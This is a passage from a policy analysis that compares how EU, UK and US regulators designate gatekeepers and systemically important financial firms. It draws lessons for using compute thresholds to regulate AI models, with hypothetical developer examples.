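The Commission must also designate a company that falls below one or more of the numerical thresholds but meets the three underlying requirements. It used this power to designate Apple for iPadOS, its tablet operating system. The Commission considers factors such as the company's size, its advantages from data and network effects, and how hard it is for customers to switch. Like Annex XIII of the AI Act, this list has no weights or passing score, but the Commission uses it to answer a somewhat clearer question, whether a service is an entrenched gateway.

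Using this freedom takes more work. The Commission must open a formal market investigation, try to give the company its preliminary findings within six months and try to finish within twelve. The case of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, is a good test of how long this takes in practice.

The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and announced on 25 June 2026 its preliminary view that both should be designated as gatekeepers, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*. Neither service met the quantitative thresholds. These suit services with tens of millions of consumers, whereas cloud companies sell mostly to other companies. The Commission relied instead on the two services' large customer bases, the cost of switching and their long hold on the market. The News International's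 *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) called the move unprecedented for cloud services.

As part of its reasoning, the Commission found that the AI tools and partnerships of AWS and Azure had become a decisive factor when companies chose a cloud service, and that much of the business created by demand for AI stayed within the two companies' own ecosystems. Amazon and Microsoft could then inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing.

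In October, Bloomberg reported that the Commission had drafted a decision on AWS and Azure and planned to adopt it in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The Commission designated both services on 8 December 2026, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that Sina republished as *欧盟将亚马逊和微软的云服务列为“守门人”规则监管对象* (2026). They are the first cloud services in the regime, and the companies have six months to comply.

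The preliminary findings came about five weeks after the six-month target, and the decision came about three weeks after the twelve-month one. The targets are not binding, and the delays were small. But the duties will start in June 2027, almost nineteen months after the Commission opened the case, even though the companies are among the best-known in the world and the Commission already supervises both as gatekeepers for other services.

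The three EU procedures compare as follows:

| | DSA | DMA, above the numbers | DMA, below the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what | The Commission shows that the service has 45 million users | The company shows that it is not a gatekeeper | The Commission shows that the company is a gatekeeper |
| Time for a decision | No deadline | 45 working days, plus a target of 5 months if the Commission investigates an objection | Target of 12 months |
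| Duties begin | 4 months after notification | 6 months after designation | 6 months after designation |
| Examples | ChatGPT, Zalando, Wikipedia | Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta | iPadOS, AWS, Azure |

The DMA has two more provisions for companies below its numerical thresholds. If a company persistently obstructs an investigation, the Commission may designate it based on the facts available. If a company is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission may impose only the duties needed to stop it from gaining that position unfairly. Larkfield's new assistant could fall under the second provision years before 2029.

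### The UK's case-by-case method

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has no presumption based on user numbers. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, must investigate each firm and make its case before designating it. A British investigation therefore has more in common with the Commission's cloud case than with the listing of ChatGPT. The authority made its first designations in 2025.

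The British method suits a national regulator with only a few very large firms to consider, since on Kaplow's account drafting precise thresholds for so few is not worth the work. It also avoids the problem of a company meeting a threshold for reasons unrelated to market power, as Microsoft argued Bing did. But a case-by-case regime can cover only the firms that the regulator's staff and priorities allow it to investigate. Under the DMA, by contrast, a company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission, which then has to decide whether to designate it.

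### What carries over to AI models

A regulator can count a model's users only after release. Before then, a user threshold would treat a model that can hack into banks the same as a harmless one, because neither has users. If spies stole the weights of Larkfield's model Osprey in May, before its planned release in June, a user threshold would not have required Larkfield to guard them. AI laws meant to prevent theft or accidents during testing need a trigger that applies before release, such as training compute.

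User numbers also measure reach, which matters more for some harms than for others. A chatbot that gives teenagers bad dieting advice does more damage with 100 million users than with a thousand, but one capable criminal with access to Wren could do serious harm even if Wren had only 200 customers. The AI Act is therefore right to make user numbers one of several criteria when the Commission considers a model below the compute threshold, though they are a poor substitute for testing what the model can do.

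Platforms also change more slowly than models. The EU can spend a year studying Azure because Azure will still be there at the end, with mostly the same customers. In that year Larkfield could release Osprey, replace it and stop selling it. An investigation of Osprey could therefore end with a decision about a model that few people still used, and Larkfield could say that its successor was different.

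Platform law has a partial answer, which is to designate the service or company and let its products change. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT's search function, the designation stays in place. Designating "Larkfield's frontier models" as a group would similarly save the regulator from starting again with each release. Like other company-based rules, this would also cover harmless models, but the regulator could exempt those as they appear.

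The DSA also partly solves the problem of counting users before release. A designated provider must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot has 50 million EU users and runs on Heron. Because of those users, Larkfield could have to assess the risks of moving the chatbot to Osprey before making the switch, even though nobody has used Osprey yet. The duty would cover the harms in the DSA, such as illegal content and threats to public security, and a startup with no previous product would escape it.

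Some of the DMA's procedure would transfer easily to AI. The DMA sets a deadline for the Commission to answer a company's objection, and the AI Act could do the same for a provider that disputes the presumption of systemic risk. A rule that lets the regulator decide on the available facts would be even more useful for AI, because a developer controls most of the evidence about its own model and could otherwise gain by refusing to cooperate. Preliminary findings and a chance to inspect the file would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint in June, but that process would have taken longer than a weekend.

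The DSA's exit rule would work less well for AI models. Stripchat came off the list because its audience shrank, which regulators could see from the user figures they were already monitoring. A model's training compute never falls, so Heron would stay above the AI Act's threshold even if most users had moved to better models and Larkfield had only ten customers left.

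## Designating banks, insurers and other financial firms

After the financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set stricter rules for financial firms whose collapse could hurt the whole economy. The act used both a threshold and individual designation to decide which firms the rules covered. Any company that owned a bank and had at least $50 billion in assets was covered automatically. An insurer or finance company was covered only if a new body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designated it.

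Some thirty banks met the automatic test, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The Council designated four other firms, the last in December 2014, and all four had left its list by October 2018. The Federal Reserve supervised both groups, which had similar kinds of duties, such as holding more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses). The comparison with AI is imperfect, because banks already had federal supervisors before Dodd-Frank and states mostly supervised insurers. But a class rule and individual designation are rarely used side by side for the same purpose.

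### How the Council chose firms

The Council has ten voting members, most of them heads of federal financial regulators, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. A designation needs the votes of two thirds of the members then serving, including the secretary's. Under the Act, the Council can designate a firm if serious financial distress at the firm could threaten US financial stability, or if the firm's size, activities or links to other firms could. The Council restated both grounds when it proposed new guidance in the Federal Register (2026).

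Neither ground contains a number, so in 2012 the Council published a three-stage process that began with a numerical filter. A firm moved to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or assets worth 15 times its shareholders' equity. The filter gave the Council's staff a list of firms to examine but put no duties on those firms. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold in a similar way, to decide which AI models to examine.

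In the second stage, staff studied each firm using public information and data from its existing regulators. In the third, the Council asked the firm itself for information and voted on whether to propose designating it. The firm could then ask for a hearing before the Council voted again.

MetLife spent seventeen months in the third stage, from July 2013 to December 2014, longer than the European Commission later took to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Council made its first designations almost three years after the Act became law. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets did not have to be designated individually, though the Federal Reserve still had to write the detailed standards for them.

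### Four firms in, four firms out

| Firm | Designated | Left the list | Time on the list | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | June 2016 | Nearly 3 years | Council vote, after the company sold most of its business |
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | September 2017 | Just over 4 years | Council vote, 6 to 3 |
| Prudential | 19 September 2013 | October 2018 | About 5 years | Council vote |
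| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | March 2016 | 15 months | Court judgment |

The designation dates come from the law firm Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). AIG, an insurer, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had both taken federal bailout money during the crisis. Prudential and MetLife, also insurers, had avoided it by selling stock, according to American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution, the usual name for a firm under these rules.)

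ThinkAdvisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, FSOC Is Now in Retreat* (2018) reported that companies complained the process was opaque, inconsistent and even political. The Council had designated AIG after it shrank, but never Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway or BlackRock, the world's largest money manager. There was a reasonable argument for treating BlackRock differently, because it invests clients' money and most losses would fall on the clients. Insurance Journal's *AIG, GE Capital Systemic Risk Designations Renewed* (2014) reported that the Council had turned its review of asset managers towards "industry-wide products and activities" that year. But a designating authority usually explains only the designations it makes, so designated firms have no official account of why a rival was left out.

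The Act requires the Council to reconsider each designation every year. In 2014 it kept both AIG and GE Capital on the list. GE announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital, and the Council removed the company about fourteen months later because the changes had greatly reduced the danger it posed. Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary, said this showed that designation was "a two-way process" (Treasury Department). The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, was less sure that others could follow, because GE Capital got out by selling much of itself and it remained unclear what a different kind of company, such as an insurer, would have to do to be removed.

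A bank with more than $50 billion in assets could escape the stricter rules only by shrinking, but it knew by how much. GE Capital had no such threshold, so the Council had more freedom to judge what remained of the company, and the company had to guess what would be enough.

Six of the nine Council members who took part, exactly two thirds, voted to remove AIG's designation. The heads of the consumer finance bureau, the deposit insurer and the housing finance agency voted against removal, and another member recused himself (Turner, 2017). President Obama had appointed all three dissenters, but he had also appointed the Federal Reserve's chair, Janet Yellen, who voted for removal. At least one official with no political reason to favour removal was therefore persuaded by the evidence that AIG had changed.

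Prudential's removal is harder to explain by changes at the company. National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* quotes Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, as saying that the decision followed "a detailed analysis" of the company. Prudential said that it had never met the standard. *The Last SIFI*, in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, called the decision unwise and illegal. Braun (2021) notes that the removal came after the Treasury had signalled that it would change how the Council made designations. The law was the same in 2013 and 2018, but the people applying it and their view of it had changed.

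### What the court found missing

MetLife, the largest US life insurer, sued over its designation in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded it on 30 March 2016. Under US law, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly from the evidence and the law. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Collyer found that the Council had ignored, or at least departed from, two definitions in its own guidance. She called its review of MetLife "fatally flawed", and the government vowed to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2016).

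The Council had assumed that MetLife was already in distress and examined the consequences, without considering how likely that distress was. Its 2012 guidance listed factors that affect a firm's vulnerability, such as heavy borrowing and reliance on short-term funding, and Collyer read the guidance as a commitment to assess that vulnerability. The Council's approach had some support in the Act, which covers firms whose distress "could" threaten stability and sets no minimum probability of distress. But an agency that departs from its published guidance has to admit this and explain why, and the Council had not.

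The Council also had not estimated how much damage MetLife's failure would do. It added up other firms' gross exposures to MetLife, which are the full amounts before subtracting collateral. Suppose an insurer owes banks and investors $90 billion, collateral covers $60 billion, and the insurer's remaining assets would repay half of the rest. The gross exposure is $90 billion, but the creditors would lose $15 billion. The guidance required damage serious enough to hurt the broader economy, and Collyer wanted reasoned projections of losses before accepting that MetLife's failure would cause it.

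Judge Collyer's objection about cost went beyond the Council's guidance. The Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife because it saw cost as unrelated to whether the company posed a threat. MetLife argued that the extra burden might itself weaken the company. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that overturned an environmental rule because the agency had ignored the rule's costs. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* explains her reasoning that an agency can't know whether its action does more harm than good if it doesn't consider costs.

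The court did reject MetLife's claim that it was not a financial company under the Act, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). The Council could therefore have tried again to designate MetLife with a better analysis.

The government announced an appeal of the MetLife ruling on 7 April 2016. The appeals court heard arguments that October but had not ruled by April 2017, when President Trump ordered a review of how the Council made designations. In January 2018 the Council and MetLife agreed to drop the appeal, so no higher court decided whether the Council must consider costs or the likelihood of distress. A district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so the main effect of the ruling has come through the Council's own guidance.

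An automatic threshold is much less vulnerable to a legal challenge like MetLife's. A bank with $60 billion in assets could not escape the rules in court by showing that it was unlikely to fail or that the rules cost too much, because Congress had already settled those questions for the whole class. An agency that designates an AI model has to answer those questions for that model.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

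The Council has rewritten its approach under each administration since 2019, without any change in the grounds for designation:

| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Council starts | Numerical filter of firms | Risky activities across the industry | No fixed order | Risky activities across the industry |
| Likelihood of the firm's distress | Vulnerability factors, which the Council did not apply to MetLife | Assessed | Not required | Assessed |
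| Costs weighed against benefits | No | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Impairment causing "significant damage" to the economy | Impairment causing "severe damage" | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | Impairment causing "severe damage" |

Under the 2019 guidance, the Council would first look for dangerous products or practices and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a firm only if that failed. The guidance also adopted the cost and likelihood requirements from Collyer's ruling, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped these requirements so that the Council could respond to a threat by whichever route suited it. A firm designated under the 2023 guidance could have sued using MetLife's cost argument, but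 the Council never used the guidance to designate anyone.

On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach (Treasury Department). The previous summer, business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce had asked for the 2023 guidance to be repealed (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). In July 2026 the Council was still working on a final version (Treasury Department, *READOUT*, 2026). At its meeting on 29 September it voted only on its budget and minutes (Treasury statement in Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

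The proposal would also add a step before designation, in which the Council would identify changes that the firm or its regulators could make to remove the threat. It would generally expect those changes within 180 days. Anthropic got its Fable model back in a similar way, by training a better classifier, but only after the Commerce Department had imposed controls.

Supporters of the proposal's approach reasonably argue that designation can distort competition. If the Council designates one insurer and leaves out another that sells the same products, customers may move to the second for reasons unrelated to price or quality. A rule about the activity would treat both alike. The Council concedes that regulating activities is less targeted, and that starting with activities and adding a cost-benefit analysis may delay its response to a threat that designation would handle better.

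Opponents doubt that the Council would ever designate a firm. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), filed with two other advocacy groups, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) agrees that the path to designation would become longer and narrower. The Council also seems to expect few cases, since its paperwork estimate assumes that one firm would respond to requests, spending a total of 20 hours a year.

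The Council would keep the Act's emergency power, which lets it skip the usual notice and hearing if two thirds of its members agree that a threat is too urgent for them. Congress wrote both a slow and a fast procedure for financial firms, while in June 2026 the Commerce Department had only an export-control letter for AI models.

### The bank threshold moves to $250 billion

The automatic rule was easy to apply, but by 2018 many legislators thought it covered too many banks. A regional lender with $60 billion in assets faced the same kind of rules as JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2 trillion. That May, Congress raised the automatic threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. For banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the stricter standards.

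The Federal Reserve used this freedom in 2019 to create four categories of banks, which its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) also describes. Category I covers the most important global banks. Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, and Category III at $250 billion. Banks with at least $100 billion that don't qualify for a higher category go into Category IV, which has the lightest standards. A bank can also be placed in a higher category because of its activities or funding. For example, a bank with $180 billion in assets goes into Category II if it has $75 billion in cross-border activity, and into Category III if it relies on $75 billion of risky short-term funding.

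This is still a class rule, but it considers more than total assets. Its drafters could add the extra tests because banks already reported the data every quarter. An AI regulator that wanted similar categories would first have to require developers to measure and report things such as their models' scores on hacking tests.

In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested raising the bank thresholds in line with economic growth. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis on risk.net, calculates that growth since the last update would raise them by 41.8%. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold would become about $355 billion, and five banks would leave Category III. In June Bowman told Congress that the Fed was updating its thresholds to reflect growth and inflation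 (Roland (2026), *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). Indexing makes sense when a quantity grows merely because prices rise, but training compute grows for other reasons.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. That was over the original $50 billion line and under the new one, so the bank was in Category IV. Its customers, mostly technology companies and their investors, had deposited far more than the government insures, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, which together made up more than four fifths of the bank's deposits.

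Two days after the failure, the government invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system and protected all the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit. Officials thus treated the bank's failure as a systemic risk, even though the 2018 law had left the bank outside the automatic class.

On 28 April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then the supervisors, who had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. He also blamed the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, saying this response had lowered standards, made the rules more complicated and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

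The review also estimated that, under the liquidity rule that applied before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The change of threshold therefore mattered, because the old rule would have revealed the shortfall and forced the bank to act. But no liquidity rule makes a bank ready to repay four fifths of its deposits in two days. Supervisors also already had reasons to intervene, since they had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the usual number for similar banks.

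The bank's rapid growth was another problem. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, but it entered the stricter supervision programme for large banks only in 2021. Because of transition periods, it would not have faced its first official stress test, which simulates a severe recession, until 2024. A threshold based on total assets also did not measure the danger of relying on a concentrated set of uninsured depositors. A supervisor with the power to designate firms might have noticed that danger, but the bank's supervisors had already noticed much of it and acted slowly.

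### Scoring the largest banks

Regulators assess the biggest international banks with a score instead of a single size threshold. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, designed the scoring method. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, uses it to publish an annual list of global systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital.

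The score has five equally weighted parts. They are size, links to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, complexity, and activity across borders. For each part, a regulator divides the bank's figure by the total for a worldwide group of large banks. In simplified form:

score = 10,000 × the average of the bank's five shares

Suppose a bank called Marlow has the following shares of the world totals: 1.5% for size, 1.2% for links, 0.8% for replaceability, 1.6% for complexity and 1.3% for cross-border activity. The average is 1.28%, which gives a score of 128, just below the cutoff of 130. In the full method, most parts combine several indicators, and the replaceability score is capped so that a bank that dominates payments does not get its whole score from that.

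Each figure is a share of the total, so Marlow's score can rise if other banks shrink, even when its own business stays the same. The definition of "high-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act is similarly relative, but bank regulators publish the totals, so Marlow can calculate its score with a spreadsheet.

Under the Basel method, a home supervisor can propose adding a bank that scores below 130 to the list. The Committee reserves this for exceptional cases and requires documented, verifiable evidence. Supervisors must judge how much damage the bank's failure would cause, without considering how likely it is to fail. Collyer faulted the Council for taking the same approach in the MetLife case, but the Council's own guidance had indicated that it would consider the likelihood of failure, whereas the Basel method openly excludes it.

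The American version leaves less room for discretion. A US bank that scores above 130 is designated. It then calculates a second score with fixed multipliers and must hold the larger of the two amounts of extra capital that the scores produce, which is at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. On the second score, the requirement rises by half a percentage point for each band of 100 points, so moving from 229 to 230 can add $5 billion to the capital required of a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

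In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to make these jumps smaller and adjust the multipliers each year for economic growth and inflation. Its board approved the proposal and a related package 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

### Banks that stay small or shrink in December

Economists can measure banks' efforts to avoid a threshold by looking at the distribution of bank sizes. Suppose that before a law, twelve banks had $8 billion to $10 billion in assets and another twelve had $10 billion to $12 billion. The law then puts extra duties on banks above $10 billion, and a few years later eighteen banks are in the lower range and six in the upper. Six banks seem to have stayed below $10 billion on purpose. The profits each gave up by not growing are a rough guide to what it thought the duties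 would cost.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses this reasoning to estimate the cost of regulation. It models banks that choose whether to stay just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion, then estimates the regulatory cost that would produce the observed distribution of bank sizes. That cost was substantial, but well below what banks reported in surveys. The estimate is more useful than a count of banks below the line because it checks the industry's complaints against its behaviour, but it depends on the model's assumption about how banks would have grown without the law.

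Global banks can also lower their scores for a single day. US banks use values reported on 31 December to calculate the score that determines whether they are on the list. Suppose Marlow's share of complex activity is 1.8% for most of the year and 1.6% on the last day. Its score would be 132 on an ordinary day and 128 on 31 December, so it would avoid the extra capital despite being above the line for nearly the whole year.

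Berry, Khan and Rezende, three economists at the Federal Reserve, looked for this pattern among the largest US banks in 2020. They found that the banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter mainly by cutting the face value of their privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2022) compared year-end figures with those of other quarters and found a similar dip in several activities at globally important banks. The dip was larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score. This difference matters because all banks might do less business at the end of December for ordinary reasons.

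The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would use averages for some indicators that banks now measure on one date, to reduce the incentive for temporary year-end changes. With an average share of complex activity close to 1.8%, Marlow would be on the list. An AI developer can't make a similar temporary cut to get under a compute threshold, because the total compute used to train a model never falls.

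### The end of the insurers' list

The Financial Stability Board began a similar list for insurers in July 2013. It named nine, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. Under a method from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, supervisors scored insurers and then applied their own judgment, much as they did with banks. The Board last updated the list in 2016.

In 2019 the association adopted a different approach, the holistic framework. It reasoned that danger can come from many insurers doing the same thing at once, such as selling similar assets in a falling market, as well as from the failure of one very large insurer. A list of nine insurers does not address the first danger. The Board suspended its list from 2020 and ended it in December 2022. By then the US Council had no insurers on its own list either.

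Supervisors now collect data each year from about sixty large insurers and from national markets, and apply stricter supervision where they find a risk. The Board can still say publicly that it considers a particular insurer systemically important. This approach works without a list because insurers already report to a supervisor whether or not they are on one. Most AI developers do not, so a regulator that gave up its threshold or its list might also lose its main source of information about them.

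## Covering too many models and missing dangerous ones

Banks report their assets every quarter, so officials who change a bank threshold can see in advance which banks it will cover. Lawmakers who chose compute thresholds for AI had much less information. At the end of 2023, four known models were above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and none was above the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order. Since then, many more developers have crossed both thresholds, and the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model.

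### How many models are above the lines

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that developers will have released a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the 90% interval is 45 to 148.

They began with the total compute available for AI work and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4-fold and 6.3-fold) whose weights they admit are subjective. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for experiments and running models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of training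 compute. A program drew models at random until each size group had used up its share, and repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

A simplified example shows why the number of models above 10^26 operations rises so fast. If developers use 10^28 operations on training in one year and the largest run takes 10^27, models between 10^26 and 10^27 account for about 9 × 10^27. At an average of 4 × 10^26 each, that makes about 22 models. If every quantity is four times larger the next year, there are again about 22 models within a factor of ten of the largest, all of them now above 4 × 10^26. Many models in the next size group down, between 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26, also exceed 10^26, which raises the count above 22.

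| Line | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models so far | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models so far | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

*Median forecasts by Kumar and Manning, with 90% intervals in brackets.*

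Kumar and Manning tested the method on past years. The true counts fell within their intervals for every year from 2020 to 2023. For the end of 2024, the method estimated 23 models above 10^25, and other researchers had found 24. But some of their inputs rest on only six or seven years of data. Their database also includes only models that are widely used, expensive or important, which pushes the forecasts down.

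The best public list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, and it runs only to about mid-2025. It has 33 models, plus 22 that are probably below the threshold but that Epoch AI could not rule out. Even the 33 are uncertain because many developers disclose too little. Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative.

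Forecasts are therefore a better guide than counts for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest training run instead of total compute, and estimates that about 30 models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median is similar, at 24. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

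The number of models subject to legal duties will differ from all these figures. Some of the models counted are available only in China, some may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and some are so old that nobody uses them. On the other hand, companies that heavily modify someone else's model can become providers themselves.

Still, the EU's class is filling up with models far from the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, so a model that barely crosses 10^25 would then have used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover about 15 new models a year, which is much easier for a regulator to staff. But Kumar and Manning point out that such a threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier.

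### What a given amount of compute can buy

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If algorithms have kept improving at the estimated pace, which is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a developer now needs only about 5 × 10^24 operations to get the ability that took 10^26, the threshold in Biden's October 2023 order, when the order was issued. That is about a nineteenth of the order's threshold and half of the EU's.

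Some models appear to perform better than their training compute suggests. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens, which at equal size means roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores, and it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to put it above the EU's threshold, though its real total of 7.9 × 10^24 was below it. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so one such gap may be noise.

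The pace may have quickened since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR measured ability, not training compute, so its estimate does not show how much of the improvement came from more efficient training. But if AI speeds up research, it probably speeds up the search for efficient methods too.

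The price of using a model does not measure how much training a given ability needs. If Larkfield moves Heron to newer chips and cuts the price of an answer by 90%, Heron still took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Cheaper chips, competition, smaller models and better algorithms all lower prices, but only the last two bear on that amount of training. Cheaper chips instead affect a fixed threshold by bringing more ordinary models above it.

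Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and ability, even under laws that count the compute it uses, as the EU's and California's do. Suppose two developers each use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model. One uses them all for pre-training, while the other uses half to have the model attempt thousands of hacking exercises. The second model is much more likely to be dangerous. Epoch AI did not try to estimate the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores. These models use extra compute while answering, so the old relationship between training and scores may not hold for them.

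*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that all of them depend on training and none attaches a duty to running a model. Adding the compute used to run a model to the total would not help much, because it mainly reflects how popular the model is. Larkfield's model Osprey has 400 billion parameters, so it needs about 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of a thousand tokens. If users ask for a billion such answers a day, Osprey uses as much compute in 45 days as it took to train. A hacker who has Osprey work on one target for a week would barely change that total, though the week of work is what makes the model more dangerous. Compute per task would be a more useful measure, but often the user decides it, long after the developer has had to work out which laws apply.

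A small model can also be dangerous because it is specialised. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, writing that such models could be as risky as large ones or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers can set lower compute thresholds for models trained on particular kinds of data. Biden's order did so for biology, as does a US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025. The rule bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, but it puts no duties on developers. Lower thresholds work for dangers that officials anticipate. Nobody has set one for models trained on software vulnerabilities, and Wren, Larkfield's small model, would be far below the general threshold.

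### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then leading a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She thought the American and EU thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments insisted on using compute, she wanted the threshold to change with each year's models and to be used alongside other measures of risk.

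*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three conditions that a threshold like the EU's takes for granted: someone can reliably measure or report training compute, the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and it continues to do so as the field advances. Developers can meet the first condition reasonably well. Hooker disputes the other two, and the evidence since 2024 mostly supports her on the third.

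The European Commission justified the 10^25 line by saying that the abilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood", Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report, and never claimed that something dangerous happens at that point. That was a good reason in 2023, and it answers part of Hooker's critique, because a threshold based on a lack of knowledge doesn't need a theory of which abilities appear at which scale. But the reason applies only until researchers understand the models, and they have had more than three years to learn what models like GPT-4 can do. GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25, has been public since March 2023. The reason still holds for the newest models, and for some small ones that nobody has studied.

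*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California requested after the SB 1047 veto, concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. It recognized the practical strengths of compute thresholds, but noted that they become outdated as algorithms improve, that more compute is now used when models are run, and that distilled models and machine-written training data are hard to account for. It added that training compute does not reflect how a model is released. The same model can pose a modest risk behind a company's safeguards and a larger one once anyone can download it.

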